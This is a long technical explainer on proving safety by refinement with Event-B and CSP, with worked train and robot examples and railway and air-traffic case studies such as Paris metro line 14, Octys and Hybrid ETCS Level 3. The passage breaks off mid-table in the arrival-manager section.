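# Verifying autonomous and safety-critical systems by refinement with Event-B and CSP

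## Refinement, Event-B and CSP

Refinement is a way of designing and verifying a system through a series of increasingly detailed models. The first model is abstract. For a railway, it might contain only a train's position and the rule that the train never passes the end of the track. Later models add the sensors, the brakes and the messages between computers, and at each step the designers prove that the previous model allows every behaviour of the new one. This relation between the two models is also called refinement, and the new model is said to refine the previous one.

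Refining a model in steps keeps the proofs small. A direct proof that a finished controller avoids collisions has to account for every timer and message format, though most of them have nothing to do with collisions. In an abstract model the same proof may take two lines, and refinement carries the result down to the detailed models, so nobody has to prove it again. Hoang, in *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*, says that refinement splits the proof of correctness into pieces at different levels of abstraction, each easier to manage than the whole. Abrial, Butler and colleagues (2009), in *Rodin*, compare the series of models to an architect's blueprints, which progress from a sketch to full drawings. They add that nobody can open a window in a blueprint, and that for the same reason the only serious way to analyse a model is to reason about it.

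Event-B and CSP both rest on this idea but come from different traditions. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare set out Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) in a 1985 book as a notation for systems whose parts run at the same time and exchange messages. The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial presented the B method for developing software in 1996 and later its successor, Event-B, which can model a whole system, including its machinery and surroundings as well as the program.

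Proving refinement is a form of verification, which checks that a model has the properties its designers stated. Validation checks that the model and the properties describe the system people want. For example, a designer can prove that a train stops before position 100, but the property is wrong if the platform ends at 90. Abrial and Butler's group take this problem seriously. Textbook accounts of formal development start from a specification and work towards a correct program, but Abrial and colleagues object that "initially, there is no specification"; somebody has to write it and will make mistakes.

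### Machines, events and proof obligations

An Event-B model has two kinds of parts. A context holds whatever stays fixed, such as the length of the track, together with the assumptions about it. A machine holds whatever changes. It consists of variables, written v for short; invariants I(v), which are conditions that must hold at the start and after every change; and events, which are the only things that can change the variables. An event has the form

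```
any x where G(x, v) then Q(x, v, v′) end
```

x stands for parameters, which take their values when the event occurs. G is the guard, the condition under which the event may occur. Q is the action, which relates the values v before the event to the values v′ after it. An abstract model can postpone a decision by letting Q allow several outcomes, which a later model narrows. If the guards of several events hold at once, only one of the events occurs, and the model does not specify which. The basic notation does not require an event to occur when its guard holds.

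An invariant is a claim about every state the machine can ever reach, and there may be infinitely many of those. The proof therefore goes by induction. The designer proves that the initial state satisfies the invariant, and then, for each event, that the event cannot break it:

```
I(v),  G(x, v),  Q(x, v, v′)   ⊢   I(v′)          (invariant preservation)
```

The symbol ⊢ means that the formula on its right follows from the formulas on its left. Here, if the invariant and the guard hold for v, and the event takes v to v′, then the invariant holds for v′. A formula of this kind is a proof obligation. Rodin, the main tool for Event-B, generates the obligations from the model and proves the easy ones automatically.

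Unproved obligations are often useful because they reveal errors in a model. Abrial and colleagues show this with a small model of a building, in which the variable *in* is the set of registered people inside, *out* is the set of those outside, and an invariant requires that nobody belong to both. Their first version of the event Enter selects a person u from *out* and adds u to *in*. Rodin leaves one obligation unproved, with the hypothesis that u belongs to *out* and the goal that *in*, with u added, has no member in common with *out*. The goal cannot follow because the event does not remove u from *out*, so u is now in both sets. Once that action is added, Rodin proves all ten of the model's obligations automatically.

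Refinement brings in a second machine, with variables w of its own. A gluing invariant J(v, w) ties the two sets of variables together, so that each state of the detailed machine corresponds to a state of the abstract one. Suppose a detailed event with guard H(y, w) refines the abstract event with guard G(x, v). The detailed event must never occur where the abstract event could not:

```
I(v),  J(v, w),  H(y, w),  W(x, y, v, w)   ⊢   G(x, v)          (guard strengthening)
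```

The designer writes a witness, W, into the model to identify for the prover which abstract parameter x corresponds to the detailed event. Two other obligations complete the step by requiring that the detailed action produce a result the abstract action allows and that it preserve the gluing invariant.

A detailed machine usually has events with no counterpart in the abstract one, because it describes activity that the abstract machine left out. Event-B treats each new event as a refinement of *skip*, an event that is always possible and does nothing. A new event may therefore change the new variables in any way that preserves the gluing invariant, but it may not change the old ones.

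### A train with a sensor

A train runs along a track and must never go beyond position 100. The abstract machine contains the position and nothing else, in whole numbers:

```
variable    pos
invariant   pos ≤ 100
initially   pos := 5

event move
    any d where d ≥ 1 and pos + d ≤ 100
    then pos := pos + d
```

Invariant preservation is immediate because the guard already contains pos + d ≤ 100, the condition the new position must meet. The machine defines a safe move but does not specify how a train could find out whether a move is safe, which a real train cannot do by inspecting the formula.

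The refined machine adds a sensor and a variable, *room*, which stores the amount of free track the sensor last reported. The train moves 10 units whenever *room* is at least 10.

```
variables   pos, room
invariant   room ≤ 100 − pos                  (gluing invariant)
initially   pos := 5, room := 0

event move                                    (refines move, witness d = 10)
    where room ≥ 10
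    then pos := pos + 10, room := room − 10

event sense                                   (new)
    any r where 0 ≤ r and r ≤ 100 − pos
    then room := r
```

Guard strengthening for move requires a proof that a move of 10 is one the abstract machine permits:

```
pos ≤ 100,  room ≤ 100 − pos,  room ≥ 10,  d = 10   ⊢   d ≥ 1 and pos + d ≤ 100
```

The first half of the goal follows directly from d = 10. The two facts about room give 10 ≤ room ≤ 100 − pos, so 10 ≤ 100 − pos. Adding pos to both sides gives pos + 10 ≤ 100, which is the second half.

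Next, move has to preserve the gluing invariant. After the event the position is pos + 10 and the stored reading is room − 10, so the goal is

```
room ≤ 100 − pos   ⊢   room − 10 ≤ 100 − (pos + 10)
```

The right-hand side of the goal equals 100 − pos − 10. Subtracting 10 from both sides of the hypothesis gives the goal. With d = 10, the abstract action sets the position to pos + 10, as the detailed action does, so the refinement of move is complete.

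The event *sense* is new, so it must refine *skip*, and it does because it leaves pos unchanged. It must also preserve the gluing invariant, which after the event becomes r ≤ 100 − pos. The guard of *sense* contains this exact formula, so the proof is trivial. This part of the model deserves the most suspicion, because the designer has assumed in the guard that the sensor never overstates the free track, and the proof does not check that assumption.

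The train starts at 5, and nine moves take it to 95, where 5 units of track remain. A real sensor that is dirty or badly mounted reports 15 instead. Since 15 ≥ 10, the train moves from 95 to 105.

The proof is still correct. Its obligations concern only states in which the gluing invariant holds, and the state with pos = 95 and room = 15 violates that invariant because 15 is more than 5. The error lies in the assumption about the sensor, which the proof took as given. Measurements on the real sensor might have exposed it, but further work with a prover would not have.

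Designers who distrust the sensor can weaken the assumption to say only that it overstates the free track by at most e. The gluing invariant becomes room ≤ 100 − pos + e, and the train now moves only if room ≥ 10 + e. Then 10 + e ≤ room ≤ 100 − pos + e, the e cancels, and the proof succeeds as before. With e = 10, the train at 95 that receives the report 15 does not move, because it needs 20. However, with a perfectly accurate sensor this train stops for good at 85, while the earlier one would have gone on to 95. Safety also still depends on the sensor's error staying within e, since a sensor that overstates the room by 15 still sends the train from 95 to 105.

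### Standing still

The rule pos ≤ 100 is a safety property, which requires that something bad, here an overrun, never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the train arrives. The obligations so far concern only safety, and a train that never leaves position 5 satisfies all of them. If a designer replaces the guard of move with a condition that is always false, move can never occur, yet the guard-strengthening obligation holds trivially because a false hypothesis implies anything.

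Event-B has extra obligations against this. A machine deadlocks in a state if no event can occur there, and freedom from deadlock requires that in every state satisfying the invariant at least one guard hold:

```
I(v)   ⊢   (∃x₁ · G₁(x₁, v))  or  …  or  (∃xₙ · Gₙ(xₙ, v))
```

The abstract train fails this test at position 100, where no move of 1 or more fits, and it should fail because the journey is over. For such cases, Hoang gives a relative version, which requires the detailed machine to be able to continue wherever the abstract one can. The refined train passes the relative test in every state because the sense event is always possible, with r = 0 if necessary. However, the train can pass this test and still stay at position 5, reading its sensor forever.

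To exclude endless activity of this kind, the designer has to find a variant, a natural number V(v) that decreases each time one of the suspect events occurs. A natural number can decrease only finitely many times, so other events must eventually occur instead. For move, the variant 100 − pos works, since each move lowers it by 10. A variant can also be a finite set that shrinks with each such event. In Hoang's running example, a club registers people for courses, and the variant is the set of all pairs of an open course and a participant not yet registered for it. Each registration removes one pair.

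The sense event has no variant, because it can occur twice in a row with the same reading and leave the state unchanged. The designer could rule out endless sensing by allowing only one reading between moves, but then a single low reading leaves the train with no enabled event, and the relative deadlock test fails. In liveness proofs, fixing one obligation often makes another fail until someone decides what to assume about the environment, for example that the sensor will eventually report the available room.

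### Processes and their traces

CSP approaches the same questions from outside the system. Its basic object is a process, which an observer knows only through the events it takes part in. An event is a handshake, so it occurs only when the process and its environment both agree to it. Roscoe (1997), in *The Theory and Practice of Concurrency*, builds the language from a few operators:

- STOP does nothing at all.
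- a → P performs the event a and then behaves like P.
- P □ Q offers the environment the choice between P and Q.
- P ⊓ Q makes the choice internally, and the environment has no say in it.

Further operators run processes side by side, with or without common events, and hide events from outside view.

A trace is a finite sequence of events that a process can perform. The process a → b → STOP has three: the empty trace ⟨⟩, then ⟨a⟩, and ⟨a, b⟩. Only the order of events counts, and their timing does not, although a timed dialect of CSP adds an event for the tick of a clock. Refinement in the traces model is the inclusion of one set in another:

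```
P ⊑T Q     means     traces(Q) ⊆ traces(P)
```

When a detailed process Q refines an abstract process P in CSP, P can perform every sequence of events that Q can. The specification is therefore itself a process, the most permissive one the designers will accept.

Take a robot that may move freely, but must halt as soon as it detects an obstacle, before it does anything else:

```
SPEC = (move → SPEC) □ (obstacle → halt → SPEC)
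```

A programmer might implement this as two independent routines, one that drives and one that watches for obstacles:

```
DRIVE = move → DRIVE
WATCH = obstacle → halt → WATCH
```

Each routine looks reasonable alone, but if they run side by side with no event in common, DRIVE can make another move after WATCH accepts the signal obstacle and before WATCH gets to halt. The pair then has the trace ⟨obstacle, move⟩. SPEC does not have this trace, since its only possible event after obstacle is halt, so the refinement fails. Making DRIVE take part in obstacle and halt as well fixes this, because DRIVE must then wait for the halt before it moves again.

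STOP, by contrast, refines SPEC in the traces model, because its only trace, ⟨⟩, is a trace of every process. A robot with a flat battery therefore meets the specification, even though it does nothing. Roscoe notes that a condition on traces can keep a process from doing anything stupid but "cannot force it to do anything at all". If any process satisfies a trace specification, STOP does too. The traces model is therefore suited to safety properties, while liveness properties require a model that records more about a process.

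### Refusals and divergences

The missing information is what a process can turn down. A failure is a pair (s, X), in which s is a trace and X is a set of events that the process, after performing s, can refuse however long the environment offers them. Roscoe counts only refusals in stable states, those in which the process has no internal step left to take, because a process that is still busy inside may yet change its mind about what it accepts. Hence the name stable failures. Refinement requires two inclusions:

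```
P ⊑F Q     means     traces(Q) ⊆ traces(P)   and   failures(Q) ⊆ failures(P)
```

SPEC initially offers both move and obstacle, so it can refuse only halt. STOP refuses every event, so it has the failure (⟨⟩, {move}), which SPEC lacks. STOP therefore refines SPEC when we compare only traces, but not when we also compare failures.

In a subtler case, ⊓ replaces the □ in SPEC, so the software itself decides whether to listen for move or for obstacle. The traces stay the same, because the internal choices can still produce each sequence. But the new process can settle on move and refuse obstacle. In a robot, this means that a detector can raise the alarm when the controller is not listening for it. Failures distinguish the two designs, because only the new one has the pair (⟨⟩, {obstacle}).

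One kind of fault escapes even this. Suppose the controller accepts the signal obstacle and then recalculates its route internally without end:

```
BUSY = (move → BUSY) □ (obstacle → endless internal activity)
```

All the traces of BUSY are traces of SPEC. After obstacle BUSY never reaches a stable state, so it has no refusals there to record, and before obstacle it refuses only halt, as SPEC does. BUSY refines SPEC in the stable failures model, and yet it never halts. Endless internal activity of this sort is a divergence, and CSP's most demanding standard model adds the set of traces after which a process can diverge:

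```
P ⊑FD Q     means     failures⊥(Q) ⊆ failures⊥(P)   and   divergences(Q) ⊆ divergences(P)
```

The sign ⊥ marks the convention that once a process can diverge, it counts as capable of anything from then on, because nobody can rely on it to do anything in particular. BUSY can diverge after ⟨obstacle⟩ but SPEC can never diverge, so the refinement fails.

A robot whose process passes all three checks may still never reach its destination. SPEC permits the endless run obstacle, halt, obstacle, halt, in which the robot never moves, and this can happen in a crowded corridor. Failures concern what a process is ready to do at each point, but arrival also depends on what the environment offers, so a proof of arrival has to include an assumption about the environment.

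Refinement in CSP is also transitive, so a chain of refinements from specification to implementation counts as one refinement. In addition, if Q refines P, then any system that contains Q refines the same system with P in its place. If someone can write a simple process P to stand for a real component Q, a team can therefore prove the whole system correct using P and separately prove that Q refines P.

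### How FDR and Rodin check a refinement

FDR (failures-divergences refinement) automatically decides whether one CSP process refines another. It turns both processes into graphs, with states as nodes and events as arrows. It then puts the specification into a normal form, in which each trace leads to exactly one state, and explores the pairs of specification and implementation states that the same trace can reach. At each pair, it checks whether the specification allows what the implementation can do or refuse.

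For the robot, the check takes two steps. SPEC has two states, free and obliged to halt. The implementation also has two, since DRIVE always looks the same and WATCH is either idle or alerted. FDR begins with the pair (free, idle), where the implementation offers move and obstacle and SPEC allows both. The event move leads back to the same pair, while obstacle leads to (obliged to halt, alerted). There the implementation offers halt and move, but SPEC allows only halt, so FDR stops and returns the counterexample ⟨obstacle, move⟩. FDR explores all pairs at one distance from the start before going further, so it returns a counterexample of minimum length, which makes the design easier to debug.

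Gibson-Robinson, Armstrong and colleagues report in *FDR3* that their tool checked systems with over ten billion states in a few hours. On 16 processor cores, it could visit up to seven billion states an hour while filling 70 gigabytes of storage. According to Cocotec's *FDR4*, the current version also runs on clusters of computers.

Parallel systems use up this capacity quickly. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combinations of states. FDR can compress components before combining them, though how well this works depends on the system. In Roscoe's example, compressing two processes from 1,000 states each to 100 reduces their combination from a million states to ten thousand.

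Data are harder, since every value of a variable makes a separate state. The train example has only two variables and two events, but if pos and room are whole numbers from 0 to 100, 5,151 combinations satisfy the gluing invariant. If the track is 100 metres long and the designers want millimetres, there are about five billion. A counter with no upper limit has infinitely many states, so FDR would never finish. Real numbers are also a problem, because the tools' version of CSP lacks floating-point arithmetic, according to Roscoe. Users therefore replace distances and speeds with a few symbolic values, such as near and far, or limit each variable to a small range. Extending a result for the range 0 to 7 to all numbers requires a separate argument.

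Proof in Rodin does not depend on the number of states, and nothing in the model has to be finite. The two obligations for the train took a few lines of algebra, which would be the same for a track of length 100, one million, or an unspecified length L. However, the designer has to supply the invariants. The Event-B proof depended on somebody finding the formula room ≤ 100 − pos, whereas the CSP check required no explanation of why the implementation was correct. An obligation that stays unproved may indicate an error in the model, as it did with the event Enter, or a missing invariant, or only a limit of the automatic prover, in which case the user can carry out the proof by hand. A failed check in FDR, by contrast, comes with a concrete run of the system that goes wrong.

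ProB, a tool for B and Event-B models, narrows this gap. It executes a model event by event, simulates it, and searches its states for invariant violations, provided that the variables have small enough ranges. Before attempting a proof, designers can search a small instance for counterexamples, which saves them from trying to prove something false. They can also validate the model by showing it running to people who know railways or aircraft but do not read set theory, and asking whether the system should behave this way. Neither a proof nor a refinement check can replace this validation.

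Many projects combine the approaches. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) sorts a robot's requirements by type and verifies each with a suitable tool: FDR, the probabilistic checker PRISM, or the theorem prover Isabelle, which allows real numbers in models.

### Components that learn

A learned component of a system gets its behaviour from training. It is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. Its developers choose the form of the network, a set of examples and a measure of error, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights until the error on the examples is low. Such a component may recognise obstacles in camera images, read trackside signals, or decide when a car changes lane. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware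 Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, count machine-learning modules among the black boxes in modern software, whose safety is inherently hard to verify.

Even a small trained network is difficult to verify by refinement, because refinement relates a detailed model to an abstract one, and nobody wrote an abstract model for the network to refine. The closest thing to a specification is the training set, a finite list of inputs with the right answers, and countless functions match that list but differ on other inputs. The error measure does not supply the missing specification either, because an invariant must hold in every case, and a network with a low average error can still be badly wrong on a particular image.

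One can sometimes write the specification afterwards if the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as an angle and a speed. This is not feasible for a camera, because the formula would have to define which pictures contain an obstacle in terms of the brightness of individual pixels. Nobody knows how to write that formula, which is why people train networks for this task. One can state and prove more modest properties, for example that a slight change in brightness never alters the network's answer on a given picture, but a network with that property can still be consistently wrong. Enumeration in the style of FDR does not help either, because the number of possible grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits.

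If the train's sensor is replaced by a camera and a network N that estimates the free track from a picture, the gluing invariant requires N(picture) ≤ 100 − pos for every picture the camera could take at position pos, in any weather and with any dirt on the lens. Both N and 100 − pos are exact mathematical functions, but no formula relates pictures to positions, so the obligation cannot even be written out in full.

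Designers have two options. They can assume a limit on the network's error, like the e above, prove the rest of the system under that assumption, and use tests to gather evidence about the limit. Or they can design the system so that its safety does not depend on the network. The Simplex architecture does this by handing control to a simple verified controller when the learned one comes close to danger, and a safety shield does it by removing or replacing actions that a model classes as unsafe. In Event-B, the second option means letting the network output any value and proving that the invariant still holds. For the train, a switch on the track at position 90 could cut the power to any train beyond it, whatever the network reports. Any move of 10 then starts at or before 90 and ends at or before 100, so the proof assumes only that the switch and brakes work.

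## Driverless metros and train spacing in B and Event-B

Trains suit this kind of proof unusually well. A stopped train is nearly always safe, so a controller can brake whenever it lacks the information to proceed safely, and designers can prove a great deal without any liveness property. The rails fix where a train can go, and the operator has a map of them. Train detection equipment also fails in a known, safe direction. A track circuit passes a current through the rails and detects a train when its axles short the circuit. If the circuit breaks down, it reports its stretch of track as occupied, and trains stop. A neural network that reads signals from camera images lacks this property because it can miss a red signal as well as report one that is not there.

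European standards give suppliers a further reason to use formal methods. EN 50128, which appeared in 2001, grades railway software by safety integrity level (SIL). For the most critical software, at SIL 3 and 4, it highly recommends formal methods but also permits processes that rely entirely on tests, according to Bonvoisin, who headed the reliability and safety division at RATP, the Paris transport operator (*25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, 2016). European procurement rules kept RATP from requiring the B method, so it asked in its tenders for B or a method of equivalent proving power. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) lists the recently adopted EN 50716 among the standards with which companies now align their formal models.

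### Paris line 14

In the late 1980s RATP introduced SACEM, its first software-based train control system. SACEM had already passed validation when track trials revealed unsafe behaviour, so RATP turned to proof. A group of software experts, including Abrial, tried to prove the program without any tool and found safety faults that the test campaigns had missed. Bonvoisin reports that RATP has detected no unsafe behaviour in SACEM in 26 years of operation.

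In 1993 RATP paid for the industrial development of Atelier B, a tool that generates proof obligations for B models and proves them. Two years later it required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for the train protection software of line 14, a driverless metro line that opened in 1998.

Development in B, unlike in Event-B, ends in a program. A B specification consists of operations that other parts of the program call, and defines only the result each operation must produce. Refinements then introduce data structures and algorithms until the model contains only assignments, conditions, loops and numbers of limited size. A translator turns this last model into ordinary code, for example in Ada.

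Suppose a controller has to count the free blocks of track ahead of a train, up to a maximum of 50:

```
specification     n := the largest k from 0 to 50 such that
                       blocks 1 to k are all free

implementation    n := 0
                  while n < 50 and block n + 1 is free
                      do n := n + 1
                  invariant   blocks 1 to n are all free
                  variant     50 − n
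```

At the start n is 0, so there are no blocks to check and the invariant holds. Each pass adds one block, which the loop condition has shown to be free, so the invariant still holds. The variant decreases by 1 each time, so the loop must end. When it does, either n is 50 or block n + 1 is occupied, and in both cases no larger number would meet the specification. If the programmer had written "block n is free" by mistake, the proof would fail, because the condition would not check the block that the loop is about to add.

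The real programs are much larger. *Scalability of Formal Methods* (Mentre, 2014), a post to a mailing list on system safety, reports that the large B projects left no proof obligation open, though engineers had to prove 3.3% to 8.1% of them by hand. The higher rate is for line 14, which needed about 2,200 manual proofs, and this implies some 27,000 obligations in all. A companion post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, puts the safety-critical software of line 14 at 86,000 lines. A later project of 158,000 lines had 43,610 obligations, and its manual proofs took 4.6 person-months.

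According to Bonvoisin, the line 14 software has needed no modification since it entered service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) similarly claims more than 25 years of reliability, and quotes a 1998 remark by RATP's Claude Hennebert that the software was "almost perfect the first time". RATP paid for Atelier B and CLEARSY distributes it, so neither is a neutral source. There is also no version of line 14 built without proof to compare it with.

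RATP's later experience is better evidence because proofs and tests covered the same programs. From 2010 its engineers applied proof to finished train control software for lines 5 and 13, independently of the suppliers' validation. Bonvoisin states that every use of this approach revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, in time for RATP to fix them before the systems entered service. Bonvoisin does not report the reverse comparison, how many faults tests would find after a proof.

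*Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that a signalling system developed with B now operates on more than 100 metro lines worldwide. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* describes how Alstom and Siemens reuse their B models from one metro to the next, so these lines are not independent trials of the method. Ter Beek and colleagues count B, Event-B and their tools among the most widely used formal methods in railway research, particularly in recent and industrial studies. The European project 4SECURail projected that the benefits of adopting formal methods would be about five times the cost.

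### Unit tests and the limits of the proof

Advocates of B often claim that proof removes the need for unit tests, which run one piece of a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with its specification. This is largely true for code produced by refinement. The 50 blocks in the example can be free or occupied in about 10¹⁵ combinations, and the proof covers all of them, while a tester can try only a few thousand.

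Other tests remain necessary. For the Canarsie line in New York, whose on-board software alone was larger than all the critical software of line 14, engineers spent 28 person-months formalising the requirements, nine on refinement and nine on manual proof. They then spent another nine on functional tests, which check the program against what the railway needs. RATP found that proving finished software instead of running validation tests cut the total validation workload by roughly a quarter. Much of the code in a train control system is also developed without B. One project combined about 100,000 lines of B with 110,000 handwritten lines for functions not critical to safety.

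A proof in B covers the source code but not its compilation or execution, so a faulty compiler can still produce an unsafe program from correct code, and a failing processor can run a correct program wrongly. CLEARSY's *How to Model System Properties in a Software Formal Model* (2024) uses B only to address errors in developing the software and leaves random hardware failures to a special safety computer.

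Configuration data need separate checks because the counting loop assumes that the data file lists every block in the right order. If the file omits block 7, the loop can report a clear track while a train stands on that block. Siemens's proved software relies on assumptions about the track layout that engineers must validate for each line. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues (2011) worked with Siemens on this problem in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*. RATP uses OVADO, a tool that evaluates rules in B notation on the actual data. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) applies similar checks to European trackside data and describes a plan to add language models.

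### Proving that trains keep apart

The most serious gap is that the specification itself may be wrong. RATP faced this problem with Octys, a communications-based train control (CBTC) system that it has installed on several Paris metro lines since 2010.

In a CBTC system, the computer on each train estimates the train's position from a map, beacons along the track and on-board sensors, and sends the estimate to a trackside zone controller. The zone controller determines which parts of the track are occupied and sends each train a limit it must not pass. The on-board computer then keeps the speed low enough for the train to stop before that limit. An older system, the interlocking, still moves and locks the switches. Different companies can supply the parts of Octys, so each might meet its own requirements while the railway as a whole remained unsafe.

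RATP commissioned CLEARSY to prove from the specifications that trains cannot collide or derail on uncontrolled switches. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Comptier, Déharbe and colleagues, 2017) explains how the engineers built the proof around protection zones. A train's protection zone is the stretch of track within which its own brakes will keep it, as long as nothing else on the track changes. The engineers set out to prove that every function of Octys leaves these zones safe from collision and derailment. The argument does not depend on the layout of a particular line. The engineers did not know the interlocking's design in detail, so they assumed that it was safe before Octys was installed and proved only that Octys preserves this safety.

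The length of a protection zone depends on the train's speed, its brakes and the slope of the track. A train travelling at 20 metres per second on flat track, with a guaranteed braking deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, needs 200 metres to stop. If the brakes take two seconds to engage, the train needs another 40 metres. On a descent of 5 metres in 100, gravity cancels about half of the braking, so the braking distance increases from 200 metres to roughly 400.

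In an earlier Event-B proof for New York's Flushing line, CLEARSY had to account for the worst combination of brake failures and slippery rails, the uncertain weight of the passengers, the energy in the rotating axles, and the residual acceleration before the brakes engage (*System Level Formal Verification*). If the calculation omits one of these, the zone is too short and the theorem does not apply to the real train.

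The zone controller in Octys keeps its own record of the trains so that a broken track circuit does not stop traffic. The interlocking treats a stretch of track as free if either the circuit or the zone controller reports it free, so it registers a train only when both report one. A track circuit takes about 0.2 seconds to signal a train and the zone controller takes longer, so the interlocking registers the train later than it would with the circuit alone.

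This delay can make a train disappear from the interlocking's records. Suppose the train moves from stretch A to the adjoining stretch B. If A becomes free in the records before B becomes occupied, the interlocking may unlock a switch in front of the train. Let Tmin be the shortest delay before a stretch becomes free after a train leaves it, and Tmax the longest delay before a stretch becomes occupied after a train enters it:

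```
A becomes free at the earliest at       (rear leaves A) + Tmin
B becomes occupied at the latest at     (front enters B) + Tmax
```

The records always contain the train if B becomes occupied no later than A becomes free. This holds if

```
Tmax − Tmin  ≤  (rear leaves A) − (front enters B)
```

The right-hand side is the time the train takes to travel its own length, which is shortest for the shortest train at the highest speed. The condition for the whole line is therefore

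```
Tmax − Tmin  ≤  MinLength / MaxSpeed
```

For a train of 75 metres at 20 metres per second, the limit is 3.75 seconds. If Tmin is 0.5 seconds and Tmax is 5 seconds, A can become free 4.25 seconds after the front of the train enters B, while B becomes occupied only after 5 seconds. For the 0.75 seconds in between, the interlocking has no record of the train.

Octys's parameters satisfy the inequality, but Comptier and colleagues found neither the condition nor the argument for it in the specifications. Engineers who later shortened the trains or slowed the messages would have had no warning that they were endangering the switches. The full proof also allows for small gaps between track circuits and for the parts of a train that extend beyond its outer axles.

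A signal turns red when a train passes it, but also when an operator cancels the train's route in an emergency. The zone controller receives only the signal's colour and an inexact train position that is a few seconds old, so it cannot always determine which has happened. If it never ordered braking, a train could enter a cancelled route just as a switch in it began to move, but braking at every doubtful red signal would keep stopping trains that had passed normally. Octys therefore waits before braking, and the proof established how long it can wait and still stop the train before the cancellation takes effect.

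The engineers had worked out the reasons for each property in prose before they turned to Event-B. This reasoning was far from complete until they had written and proved the models, some of which revealed cases that the prose had missed. They also checked that a proof failed once they removed any of its assumptions. This check is useful because a model that omits part of the problem may make a property too easy to prove. When no proof used a requirement the specification marked as safety-critical, they had to ask the railway experts what it was for. The work was unfinished in 2017, but CLEARSY has since announced that it proved the safety of Octys and completed some aspects of the specification.

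In 2019 a team of engineers and researchers used Event-B to examine a zone controller whose 12,000 lines of code had been developed with the B method. The existing B proof showed that the code followed its specification, but the specification contained only the software's own data. The Event-B model added the trains' real positions and assumptions about how they can move. The team then proved that the software's protection envelope always covers the track a train actually occupies. This property links the program to the railway, just as the gluing invariant in the first section linked the stored reading to the free track.

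### Virtual track sections and a model that controlled trains

Conventional signalling divides a main line into sections, each with a detector, and normally allows only one train in each section at a time. Shorter sections let trains run closer together but require more detectors. At Level 3 of the European Train Control System (ETCS), trains report their positions by radio, so the railway can do without detectors. However, a locomotive's position does not show whether the last wagons are still attached, so trains also need equipment that monitors their integrity.

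Hybrid Level 3 keeps the existing detectors and divides each detector's section into virtual subsections, which exist only in software. Suppose a section has three subsections and a train confirms that it is complete and entirely within the third. The detector still reports the whole section as occupied, but the software can release the first two subsections for the next train. If the train cannot confirm that it is complete, the software must not release them, because wagons it has lost may be standing there.

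A subsection can be in one of four states:

- Free: it is certainly empty.
- Occupied: it contains a train in radio contact and nothing else.
- Unknown: it contains no train in radio contact, but something else may be there.
- Ambiguous: it contains a train in radio contact and possibly something else.

The specification defines twelve transitions between these states, each with several cases, and adds priorities and timers.

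In June 2017 the signalling company Thales asked computer scientists in Düsseldorf to help demonstrate the concept on a British test track that December. *Using a Formal B Model at Runtime* (Hansen, Leuschel and colleagues, 2018) describes how they expressed the rules as a B model with 45 constants and 28 variables. They had no time to refine the model to code, so they ran the model itself in ProB. Whenever a train or a detector sent a message, a surrounding program passed it to ProB, which ran the matching operation and computed the new state of the track. The program then sent the resulting virtual signals to Thales's radio block centre, the computer that gives trains permission to move.

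ProB was fast enough for this work. In one six-minute run, it took between 0.03 and 0.14 seconds per event, except for one that took 0.31 seconds. The team finished on time and demonstrated all the required scenarios with simulated and real trains. The tests used a straight track without switches, and the team did not prove anything about the model. Its members later wrote that they did not yet understand Hybrid Level 3 well enough to see why it was safe or how to plan a proof.

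The model was more valuable as a check on the specification, in which Hansen and colleagues found more than 30 problems. Some were ambiguities, such as whether a detector's message could change a train's recorded location or only the train's own report could. The team allowed only the train's report to do so, but the specification's writers later chose the other reading, which required further corrections.

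Hansen and colleagues believe that a rule for finding "ghost trains", objects on the track that are not in radio contact, contained "or" where it needed "and". A detector usually responds to a train before the train's next position report arrives, so under the published rule the software would have treated an ordinary train entering a free section as a ghost train.

Another error could have caused a collision. It arises when a train with permission to enter the next section loses radio contact on the way. After a while, the software marks the train's last reported subsection as unknown and starts marking others too, but a faulty stopping rule ends this too early. The train is then on a subsection that the software shows as free, so a following train could receive permission to enter it. Hansen and colleagues found this state by simulating the trains' real positions alongside their positions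 in the software.

In *An Event-B Model of the Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3 Standard*, Mammar, Frappier and colleagues used proof to check the same specification. They built an Event-B model with four refinements and discharged all its proof obligations in Rodin except those for the rules that compute the states of the subsections. These rules were ambiguous and could give different results for the same situation.

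## An air traffic arrival manager in Event-B

An aircraft on its approach cannot stop and wait for better information, so air traffic controllers plan the order of landings in advance. An arrival manager (AMAN) is software that predicts landing times from flight plans, radar, weather information and aircraft performance data, and proposes a sequence that makes good use of the runway. According to the case study page of ABZ 2023, a conference on state-based formal methods, one controller plans the sequence with AMAN while another watches the radar and gives pilots their instructions.

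*AMAN Case Study* (Palanque and Campos, 2023) sets the conference a modelling exercise based on some functions of real arrival managers. AMAN recomputes the schedule about every ten seconds. Between updates, the planning controller can move an aircraft to another minute, put it on hold, block minutes in which the runway is unavailable, and zoom the display in or out. The controller and AMAN therefore change the same schedule, and each has to work with the other's latest changes.

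### From a set of aircraft to pixels

Computer scientists in Düsseldorf and Linz, some of whom had worked on the Hybrid Level 3 model, built an Event-B model of AMAN in eleven machines. Vu (2025), in *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*, describes the result. The most abstract machine, M0, contains only the set of scheduled aircraft and one event, AMAN_Update, which replaces this set with any other. Each later machine adds one part of the system:

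| Machine | What it adds | Proof obligations | Proved by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | The set of scheduled aircraft | 0 | 0 |
| M1 | Landing times, separation, moves by the controller | 16 | 1 |
| M2 | Aircraft on hold | 4 | 0 |
| M3 | Blocked minutes | 9 | 0 |
| M4 | Zoom, from 15 to 45 minutes ahead | 4 | 0 |
| M5 | A timeout if AMAN stops sending updates | 0 | 0 |
| M6 | Selecting an aircraft before moving or holding it | 25 | 1 |
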